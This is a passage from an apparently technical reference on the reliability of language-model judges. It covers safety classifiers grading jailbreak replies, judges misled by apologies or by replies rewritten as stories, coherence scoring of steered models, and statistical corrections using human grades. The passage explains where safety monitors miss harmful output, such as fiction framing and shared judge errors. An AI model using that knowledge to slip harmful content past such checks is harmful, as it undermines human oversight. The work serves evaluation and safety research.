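Three studies without that kind of screening found much higher agreement for two of the same judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. In Gao's study, the HarmBench classifier matched people on 90 percent of replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested both judges on 100 labelled replies from another jailbreak benchmark. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), a study of how models represent refusal, two people checked Llama Guard 3's verdicts.

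| Study | Judge | Replies | Matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 596 | 90% |
| Eiras and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 100, half harmful | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | The same 100 | 92% |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Llama Guard 3 | 97 | 95% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Average of four judges | 2,746 flagged replies, half harmful | 57% (or 53%) |

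The high figures may overstate how well the judges grade. HarmBench's developers built the set of 596 replies to validate their own classifier. The 97 replies all came from tests of one model, Falcon-Mamba, and Bosco and Srinivasan left out replies on which their two graders disagreed, which were probably the hardest. With no defence, people considered all 20 of the replies they checked harmful, compared with none of 18 with the researchers' defence, a difference so clear that a judge should do well.

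Still, Llama Guard 3 made only five errors on the 97 replies, all false passes. Both graders found only 4 of 67 flagged replies incoherent, so incoherence was a small part of the problem in that sample. But elsewhere in the project, the same judge passed broken, repetitive text that one steering method produced.

The number of tries could explain much of the difference from Schwinn and colleagues' result. An attack that generates thousands of replies and keeps those a judge flags selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for harmful answers. Even if the judge rarely errs on ordinary replies, a large share of the few replies the attack keeps can be harmless.

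### What counted as harmful

The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was useful. A compliant reply could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. StrongREJECT's definition is stricter, because a vague or unconvincing reply gets a low score. If the human graders had also required a useful answer, they would probably have labeled even fewer of the flagged replies harmful.

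The four judges also had their own definitions of harm, so some of their disagreements with people may be about the definition rather than the content of the reply. New instructions might not remove such disagreements. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned.

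The labels ranged from refusal to compliance, with no category for gibberish, so it's unclear how many of the 5,205 harmless replies were incoherent. Some may have been readable refusals or evasions that the screening judge misread.

### General-purpose models as judges

Schwinn and colleagues did not test any leading general-purpose model as a judge. Bin Safi (2026) did so in *The Missing Compliance Class* and found the opposite error. Eight judge models, including Claude Opus 5, sorted the same replies to attacks, 900 from each attacked model, into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The table shows the share of replies that each of four judges labelled compliant for two of the attacked models.

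| Judge | Replies from Qwen2.5 7B | Replies from Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B classified none of Gemma's 900 replies as compliant. It still agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78.0 percent of them, because most were clear refusals. Anyone looking only at the agreement rate would have missed that Llama was useless for finding successful attacks.

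People labelled samples of the same replies. Bin Safi weighted the samples to represent the full sets and estimated that 27.1 percent of Qwen's replies and 28.2 percent of Gemma's were compliant. On the same samples, Gemini rated 16.5 and 14.9 percent as compliant. Even a capable general-purpose judge therefore seems to have missed many successful attacks, though the samples were small and the people used a slightly different set of categories.

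At most 32 of the 900 replies were gibberish. The difficult cases were mostly replies that Gemini had labeled evasive, and people agreed with that label less than half the time.

A judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade replies to 400 HarmBench requests with 12 different prompts, all based on the same definition of harm. Claude labeled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure shifted the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

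Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the definition of harm is especially open to dispute. The rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

### Apologies and stories

Judges can also react to the tone of a reply instead of its content. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer. In one test, the replies were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond, so the correct verdict was a tie.

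GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version to the plain one by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83 points. Command R preferred the plain version by 49 points, while Command R Plus almost always called a tie. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies shifted its win rate by at most 15 points. Pairs that differ only in the apology exaggerate the practical effect because they give the judge nothing else to compare.

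Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology is a useful sign of refusal in ordinary data. A judge that relies on it can agree with people for the wrong reason, then fail when a model apologises but complies. The judges agreed with people on 62 to 71 percent of pairs, and those that agreed more weren't consistently harder to mislead.

Eiras and colleagues changed the style of whole replies. They had a language model rewrite 100 replies as bullet points, as news reports and as stories, then had a person label the new versions. Those labels matched the original ones almost perfectly, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies seemed to a human reader. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

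| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Only 50 of the replies were harmful, so each one accounts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's increase of 12 missed replies is too large to dismiss as noise. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies in story form but wrongly flagged 18 percent of harmless ones, up from 12 percent. Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

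Many attacks ask for stories, so how judges grade them matters in practice. In Bin Safi's study, Gemini labelled 26 of Qwen's replies to requests framed as fiction as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B classified none of those 26 as compliant and mostly labelled compliant answers as evasions. Their grading instructions may have contributed because they listed fiction as a typical sign of evasion, although they also required the judge to put substance before form.

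The replies in these studies are readable, and the studies mainly find that judges miss harmful replies, not that they pass nonsense. But the weakness is similar, since an apology in a reply can sway a judge much as the query's words in a search passage can.

### Panels with shared errors

Combining several judges can help when their errors differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote from three judges, chosen partly because one tended to favour the first reply in a comparison and another the second. This panel was less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, and it agreed with people about as well as the best single judge did. Apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts.

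Schwinn and colleagues found no such benefit on their flagged replies. Even after they averaged the judges' scores, there was no clear correlation with the human ratings. They also measured agreement within the panel:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict gives 1, a split of three to one gives 0.19, and an even split gives 0. For several of the 100 requests, the average was close to 1, yet the judges were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

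A further test suggests that the judges shared many of their errors, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most judges make. The researchers tested each judge on the replies that the other three had all graded wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would have been about as accurate on these replies as on the rest. Instead, accuracy fell from 54 to 17 percent for one judge and from 59 to 30 percent for another.

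Disagreements within a panel of judges can still show which replies people should read, but a team that sends people only those replies will miss the errors the judges share.

### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

Schwinn and colleagues used their labels to build two test sets. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 of their 100 requests on which the four judges were most accurate. Even on replies to these requests, the judges averaged only 70 percent accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the judges' accuracy.

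Choosing requests that are easy to judge also changes what the benchmark measures. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. A model could do well on ReliableBench and still produce the kinds of harm that the benchmark leaves out.

JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges graded correctly. Those judges' average accuracy on it is therefore at most 25 percent, and a new judge could beat them without being better on ordinary replies. The set is more useful for finding which errors a new judge shares with the old ones than for estimating how often the new judge will be right.

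## Steered models whose text loses coherence

Researchers who steer language models expect some of the output to be incoherent, so many have a judge score readability separately from other qualities. Their results suggest that a judge can recognise much of the incoherent text when asked only about coherence.

### Why strong steering breaks text

While a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. To steer it towards a concept such as carrots, researchers compute another list of numbers, a steering vector. One simple method is to average the activations for texts about carrots, average those for other texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The researchers then add the vector to the model's activations for each token it writes. In the version that Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces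 for Activation Steering*, used, the operation is:

new activation = activation + strength × length of the activation × steering vector

The steering vector has a length of 1, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation.

Weak steering towards a concept makes words about it slightly more likely. Strong steering favours those words at every step, even where they don't fit the sentence, and can move the model's activations outside their normal range. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) describe a small model steered towards carrots that repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". They tested three steering methods on four models, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. In the basic versions, whenever steering successfully introduced the concept,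 the text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. The instruction-trained versions mostly wrote as they would have without steering.

A steering vector can also encode something besides its intended concept. When Xenos and colleagues built vectors from examples that mostly shared one unrelated topic, the vectors encoded that topic too. With one simple method, the overall score for the steered text fell from 0.57 to 0.31 out of 2.

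### Three questions for the judge

A measure that scores only how closely a text matches a concept can reward incoherent text. Macocco and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of a text with the word "carrot". It gave a score of 0.60 to a passage that only repeated "carrots are carrot", and 0.54 to two normal sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that many later steering studies have adopted, has a judge score each text from 0 to 2 on three questions:

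- Concept: how fully does the text incorporate the concept?
- Instruction: is the text related to what the user asked for?
- Fluency: does the text read naturally? A text that is incomprehensible or repetitive gets 0.

The concept question measures whether the concept is present. Its prompt instructs the judge to ignore grammar and logical coherence, so a judge that gives the carrot text a high mark is following its instructions. The fluency question has to detect the incoherence. Its prompt includes neither the concept nor the user's request, so the judge can't give credit for expected words. Wu and colleagues adopted separate questions after a single combined question failed.

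The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. The table compares this with the ordinary average for some invented cases.

| Text | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that works in the concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
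| The same, but awkwardly written | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Awkward and only loosely on topic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| On topic, full of the concept, unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The last three texts have the same ordinary average, but only the first is useful as steered text. The harmonic mean stays close to the ordinary average unless one of the scores is 0, in which case the overall score is 0. In one of AxBench's examples, the judge gave gibberish 1 for concept and 0 for both instruction and fluency, so it scored 0 overall. Under the weighted rubrics used in training, however, extra mentions could make up for a contradiction.

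The order of the calculation matters too. Suppose half of a model's texts score 2, 2 and 0, and the other half score 0, 2 and 2. Every text fails, with a harmonic mean of 0, so the model's average is also 0. Averaging each of the three scores across the texts first would give 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

Researchers also use the overall score to choose the steering strength, typically by trying several strengths and keeping the one that scores highest. A judge that missed incoherent text would therefore inflate the score and lead them to choose a strength that makes the text incoherent.

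Separate scores can also reveal a decline in fluency that the concept score misses. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. With the simple method of subtracting averages, the share of replies in which the judge found the concept stayed at about 50 percent throughout, but the share it rated at least somewhat fluent fell from 65 to 13 percent as the model got stuck repeating itself.

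### How people scored the same texts

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small human check of AxBench's judge, in which five people each scored 30 outputs. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore matched people about as well as they matched each other, but the sample is too small to rule out that it is noticeably better or worse than a person.

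Macocco and colleagues ran a much larger check. They split 1,200 outputs from all their combinations of model and method among themselves and scored them without knowing which method had produced which text. The judge was OLMo2-32B, an open model. The table shows how far apart the human and judge scores were. Its last column is a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Question | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Kappa |
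|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Instruction | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |

Each row adds up to 1,188, so 12 outputs are missing from the counts. The judge and the human grader gave the same fluency score 85 percent of the time. Their scores differed by two points on only 15 outputs, so the judge rated at most 15 texts almost perfect that a person considered unreadable. This is good evidence that judges can detect at least some incoherence. The evidence would be stronger if most of the outputs had been incoherent, but the sample included models that steering barely affected and methods that rarely damage text, such as prompting. Human graders agreed with each other more than with the judge, and their average kappa with each other was 0.82 across the three questions on 30 shared outputs.

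The judge agreed more with people when it gave its score before its explanation. AxBench's original prompts put the explanation first, which uses about 150 tokens per verdict instead of 10.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a comparison between its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and human graders. The researchers selected 100 steered outputs, spread evenly over the judge's five fluency scores. Two of the researchers then scored the same outputs and resolved their disagreements. The judge matched their fluency scores on 73 percent of the outputs. Agreement was at least 78 percent at the two ends of the scale but only 55 percent in the middle, so the judge was better at telling ruined text from good text than at grading slightly damaged text. Since the researchers chose equal numbers of outputs for each score, these rates may not hold for a normal mix.

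In both checks, the researchers did the grading themselves and had an interest in finding that their judge worked. Macocco and colleagues graded with the method hidden, which at least prevented them from favouring one method over another.

### A judge stricter than people

Xenos and colleagues recruited 23 human graders to score 296 outputs from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Each grader first saw the text alone and scored its fluency, then saw the user's request, and finally saw the concept, and could not go back. For each question, graders therefore had roughly the same information as the judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers excluded anyone who did not give a fluency score of 0 to a text that repeated one sentence three times.

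People and the judge ranked the five sources in the same order. Both gave the researchers' own method an average of 1.01 and no other method more than 0.66. As with the search systems, large differences make a ranking easier to reproduce.

The judge graded fluency more strictly than people did. People gave 228 of the 296 texts the top score, while the judge gave 175 of them a 1. On average, people's fluency scores were 0.33 points higher. In other tests, most judges were too lenient. A judge that is too strict may undervalue a good steering method, but it is less likely to pass incoherent text.

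However, the judge and the people often disagreed about which texts were less fluent. Their fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 for each of the other two questions. Xenos and colleagues attribute this to people's leniency and to the large share of top scores. The second reason is more convincing, because being equally lenient on every text doesn't change how a grader ranks them. When three-quarters of the texts have the same score, there is little ranking to compare. People were also told to ignore headings, bullet points and other formatting, while the judge was given no such instruction.

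The sample wasn't a good test of whether the judge can detect incoherence. Every method ran at its best strength, so most of the text was readable. The researchers also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because text successfully steered towards punctuation looks the same as broken text. Most texts had only one human grader. On the 94 that had more, graders gave exactly the same fluency score 71 percent of the time.

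Other human checks of steering judges often concern the concept instead of readability. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge's concept scores correlated at 0.87 with people's on 432 outputs. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 paid graders scored the quality of analogies in 90 steered texts, and their scores correlated at 0.66 with the judge's. A judge could do well on either test even if it failed to detect hard-to-read text. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) comes closer to testing readability. Ten people rated text quality on 50 prompts without knowing the method used, and their average ratings followed the same trends as the judge's.

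### Readable sentences that don't answer

AxBench's fluency score covers only part of coherence, because its prompt tells the judge to disregard relevance and "coherence with any broader context". For the instruction score, the judge rates only whether the response's topic is related to the instruction, again regardless of coherence. None of AxBench's three scores measures whether the sentences fit together into an answer.

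A keyword-heavy answer could therefore do well. The incoherent answer about autumn leaves from the start of this reference would deserve a 2 for a concept such as "plant pigments" and a 2 for its topic. If the judge gave its clumsy sentences a 1 for fluency, the overall score would be 1.5 out of 2. The reply that claimed to have derived the Boltzmann distribution but contained no derivation might get full marks because its sentences were fluent and on topic.

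Results for the instruction question suggest that this risk is real. In 176 of the outputs that Macocco and colleagues scored, people gave a 1 for instruction and the judge gave a 2, the full mark. Most of these outputs only elaborated on the instruction. Asked to "Explain a belief", for example, a model defined the word "belief" instead of choosing a belief and explaining it. Under the judge's prompt, such text should get a 1. These 176 cases are nearly half of all the disagreements on that question. Without them, agreement would have been close to that on the other two questions.

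The good results for fluency may also depend on asking about it separately. In Bosco and Srinivasan's study, Llama Guard 3, which gives a single verdict on safety, passed broken, repetitive text from a steered model. Llama Guard 3 differs from the AxBench judges in both its training and the question it answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the question made the difference. A direct test would be to give the same judge the same broken texts, once with a single combined question and once with three separate ones, and compare both sets of scores with human scores.

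Researchers still use the three-score design, and some have made the fluency question more explicit. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) lists incoherence in its prompt as a reason for a score of 0. It also instructs the judge not to penalise a text for stopping mid-sentence, which happens whenever a model reaches its length limit.

### Measures that don't need a judge

Steering researchers often use perplexity as a quick check on fluency, with lower perplexity supposed to indicate more fluent text. Murugadoss and colleagues found that it tracked human scores fairly well on ordinary text, but across Macocco and colleagues' experiments its correlation with the language-model judge's fluency scores was 0. Repetition is easy to predict, so the passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, lower than the 5.2 for normal sentences about carrots. The well-formed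 question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.3.

A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, worked better. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.6. Repeated ten times, the sentence has 100 words but still only six different ones, so the ratio falls to 0.06. The ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's fluency scores, averaged for each combination of model and method. But it detects only repetition, so shuffling the words of a good paragraph would leave it unchanged.

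Yang and colleagues went further with SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that they applied to 23 methods, including prompting and further training. GPT-4o-mini scores concept, instruction and fluency, much as in AxBench. Six established benchmarks need no prompted judge:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge |
| MATH | Mathematical reasoning |
| SuperGLUE | Language understanding |
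| IFEval | Following precise instructions |
| BBQ | Social bias |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness |

On two Gemma models, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects on average. Some of these methods had beaten prompting on AxBench's overall score, so its three scores can miss damage outside the graded text.

Macocco and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice test such as MMLU can't show how a model's writing has changed. A steered model might still choose the right options while its longer answers became incoherent. But a drop in its maths score would be evidence of damage that doesn't depend on the judge's ability to recognise bad text.

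## When people must check the grades

Open-ended answers, unlike answers to a maths benchmark, need a grader, and people can seldom read them all. A research team therefore has to decide which answers people should read and what to do with the grades they give.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, with periodic human review afterward. Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that teams usually check only once. Experts grade a convenient sample, the team finds that the judge agrees with them well enough, and from then on it uses only the judge's grades.

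### Conditions that call for human grading

Checking a judge on one kind of text is a poor guide to how it will grade another kind. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, passed most of the empty replies. A check on one question can also be a poor guide to how the judge will handle another. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and judges (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

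People should also grade answers from any model trained on the judge's score, and any answers selected by that score, such as the replies kept from thousands of jailbreak attempts. Training and selection both favour whatever the judge overrates.

Questions without a reliable reference answer need human attention too. Sometimes a person only needs to check the reference, which takes less time than grading every reply.

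A surprising jump in the score is a reason to read some answers immediately. In Su's failed training run, ten random passing answers would have included, on average, eight or nine without the reference answer.

When a conclusion depends on only a few passing replies, people should read all of them. Suppose a judge passes 5 of the 1,000 replies produced by an attack. A person can read those 5 in minutes, and should, because a judge that correctly rejects 99.5 percent of bad replies would pass about 5 even if the attack never worked.

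### Tests to run first

Before relying on a judge, a team can test it on altered answers whose correct verdicts are known. The examples here use the question about autumn leaves.

| Test | Altered answer | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense with the expected words | "Chlorophyll is the daylight of the pigment carotenoids in autumn." | The judge rejects it |
| Shuffled sentences | A good answer with its sentences in random order | The coherence score falls |
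| Reversed meaning | "As daylight shortens, the tree starts making chlorophyll." | The judge rejects the claim |
| Reformatting | A good answer with headings or bullet points added | The grade stays the same |

A judge that rejected everything would do well on the first three tests, so the set also needs unaltered good answers. People must check the shuffled answers, because some answers consist of separate points that make sense in any order. For reformatting, a simple program is safer than a language model, which might correct the answer while changing its layout, a weakness of Su's reformatting test.

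A judge that gets a perfect score on a small test may still have a high error rate. If it makes no mistakes on n examples, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). A judge that rejects all 30 nonsense answers in a test, for example, might still pass up to 10 percent of such answers.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that automates some of these tests. A language model writes altered versions of answers, a person can accept, edit or reject each one, and the program compares the judge's grades with the expected ones. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of single answers. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. Judges mostly give yes-or-no verdicts on HarmBench and on FORTRESS,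 which covers threats to national security and public safety.

The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over the four.

| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0 to 52.5% | 50.0 to 61.7% | 72.5 to 82.5% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
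| Made longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording do. The results for unaltered copies, in the first row of the table, weaken that conclusion. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5 percent of unaltered copies, so layout can't explain most of their errors on the layout tests. On HarmBench, the layout scores were 7 to 18 points below the score for unaltered copies, which suggests that layout has an effect. But on FORTRESS they were only 1 to 11 points below, while paraphrasing lowered the score by 26 points.

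The most worrying result is for answers rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict. On FORTRESS, the judges graded these answers correctly half the time, no better than guessing. These figures are rough, though, because each test used only about ten answers.

The researchers also had judges read records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. In 16 of these records, the researchers had edited the agent's messages so that its behaviour should get the opposite grade. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, missed 5 of the 16 changes, and the other three judges missed 2 each. A panel of three judges did no better than the best single judge. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before the judges saw them.

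Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on HarmBench and FORTRESS and was the cheapest of the four judges, so a high price doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. No judge was reliable on every set. The harness has no test for nonsense that contains the expected words, so a team worried about such answers has to add its own.

### Passes first, then some rejections

When most answers are bad, as they often are under stress, the judge's errors tend to be bad answers that it passed. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are good, and the judge grades 95 percent of both good and bad answers correctly. It passes about 48 good answers and 48 bad ones, and rejects 2 or 3 good ones. A person who reads all 96 passes will find about 48 errors, while reading 96 random rejections would uncover fewer than one on average.

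When nearly all the answers are good, people should instead check the rejections first. If 950 of 1,000 answers are good, the same judge rejects about 48 good answers and passes only 2 or 3 bad ones.

Even when people check the judge's passes first, they can't tell how many good answers it missed if they read only those passes. In Gao's test, Qwen2.5 7B missed most of the harmful replies even though its passes were usually right.

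A team can check different fractions of the judge's passes and rejections if it picks answers at random within each group and corrects for those fractions in its estimate. Suppose a judge passes 100 of 1,000 answers. People read all 100 passes and confirm 60. They also read 90 of the 900 rejections and find 3 good answers. Since they read one in ten rejections, the team estimates that there are 30 good answers among the rejections and 90 in total. The estimated share of good answers is therefore 9 percent, compared with 6 percent from the passes alone.

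The same numbers give a sensitivity of 60/90, or 67 percent, and a specificity of 870/910, or 96 percent. The estimate of good answers among the 900 rejections is imprecise, because finding 3 in a sample of 90 is compatible with a total anywhere from about 6 to 85. Reading more rejections would narrow that range.

### An audit that found no false passes

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) checked every grade in a set of 153 data-analysis tasks. An AI agent called LAMBDA analysed a data file for each task and had to report one number. A simple program first looked for a number within 2 percent of the reference answer. If it found none, GPT-4o-mini read the agent's whole output, extracted the intended answer and compared it with the reference, with a tolerance of 3 percent. A person then read the full record of every task.

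The person accepted 72 answers and rejected 81. The automatic graders together passed 70 of the accepted answers and none of the rejected ones. Since none of the 70 passes was false, the true share of false passes is probably below about 4 percent.

This success depended on how the agent presented its answer. LAMBDA often ended with suggestions for further analysis instead of a clear result, so the researchers sent a follow-up message asking for only the number. Without the follow-up, the graders would have passed 25 of the 72. A team that checked only the passes would have found no errors and could have concluded that the agent was much worse at data analysis than it was.

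Zheng and Hsu also tested a quicker human check. Verdicts based on excerpts of at most 100 characters matched the final human verdict on 89 percent of tasks. The excerpts were better for confirming that an answer was wrong than that it was right, so a reviewer who suspects a false pass should open the full record.

One person did all the human grading and could see the automatic grades while reading the excerpts, which may have raised agreement. The tasks were also unusually easy to grade, because each had a numerical reference answer. The result supports using a language-model judge in similar conditions, but it is weak evidence of how well one would grade open-ended or incoherent text.

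### Correcting the pass rate

Human grades can also correct a judge's overall pass rate. The observed pass rate combines the good answers that the judge passes with the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

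Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of the corrected estimate.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 60 percent of answers. The true rate of good answers is then 0.40/0.75, or 53 percent. If stress lowers the specificity to 0.50, the same pass rate implies a true rate of 0.10/0.45, or 22 percent. A team that corrected the stressed model's pass rate using the judge's error rates on ordinary answers would still report 53 percent, more than twice the true figure. At a specificity of 0.40, the true rate would be 0, because the judge would pass 60 percent of the answers even if all of them were bad.

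Lower specificity also makes the corrected rate less certain, because the formula then divides by 0.45 instead of 0.75, which magnifies any error in the estimates. The table gives 95 percent margins, calculated from Lee and colleagues' formula, for a case where people grade 200 answers, half good and half bad, to measure the judge's errors, and the judge grades a very large number. The last row gives the margin if the team ignores the judge and people grade 200 answers chosen at random.

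| | Ordinary answers | Answers under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| True rate | 53% | 22% |
| Margin with the corrected judge | ±6 points | ±17 points |
| Margin with people alone | ±7 points | ±6 points |

The language-model judge makes the estimate slightly more precise on ordinary answers, but when answers are keyword-heavy and incoherent, the team would do much better to use the human grades alone.

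Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats people alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

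### Adding human grades to the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of grades without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In its basic form, the calculation is:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample people graded

Suppose a judge passes 60 percent of 1,000 answers. People grade a random 100 of them and accept 36, while the judge passes 58 of the same 100. The average difference between the human and judge grades is −0.22, so the estimate for the full set is 60 − 22, or 38 percent. The human grades alone would give 36 percent. The estimate is two points higher because the judge passed 58 percent of the sample but 60 percent of the full set.

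A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's grades get. If those grades predict human grades poorly, they get little weight, and the estimate stays close to the average of the human grades. A bad judge therefore harms this estimate less than one corrected using sensitivity and specificity.

The sampling has to follow a plan. The usual method assumes the team chooses answers without looking at earlier grades. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking models when earlier results influence which pair people compare next. A team can also sample passed answers more heavily than rejected ones if it knows the probability of choosing each answer and weights the grades accordingly. Picking answers that look suspicious is a good way to find errors, but it can't show how common they are.

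The human-graded answers should also come from the experiment itself. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on sensitivity and specificity still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Basic prediction-powered inference can fail when that share differs between the human-graded set and the full set. Neither method works with old human grades if stress has changed the judge's error rates.

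### High agreement is not enough

A judge that agrees well with people can still need the correction. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between two equal conditions, where a statistical test should find a false difference about 5 percent of the time. When the test used uncorrected scores from a biased judge, the rate was often much higher, and for scores on a numerical scale it peaked when agreement with people was high. In one simulation with pass-or-fail grades, the rate was about 37 percent even with a kappa of 0.81.

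This is probably because a judge with little random error can still have a small, steady preference for one condition. Random error would partly hide that preference, but precise scores make it look like a real difference between the conditions. With the correction, false findings stayed near 5 percent.

Arawjo also describes a real judge that produced a highly significant but false finding. The researchers combined several judges, tested them on separate data and had two people score a random subset. The judge's agreement with people was "substantial" by the usual labels. These precautions are worth taking, but they don't remove a judge's bias from the final comparison.

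### Comparing two models

Errors matter even more when a team compares models. NAAIMES recommends using the same grader and criteria for every model, but the same judge can make different errors on different models' answers.

Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the estimated difference in percentage points, with a plus sign if Gemma 3 scored higher.

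| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges ranked the wrong model first, and using one correction for both models made the error worse. PPI++ with separate labels ranked the correct model first but greatly overestimated its lead.

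The cause was visible in the judges' error rates. Fiedler used Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 1 means perfect grading, and a J of 0 means the judge is as likely to pass a bad answer as a good one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by J, so small errors become large when J is near 0.

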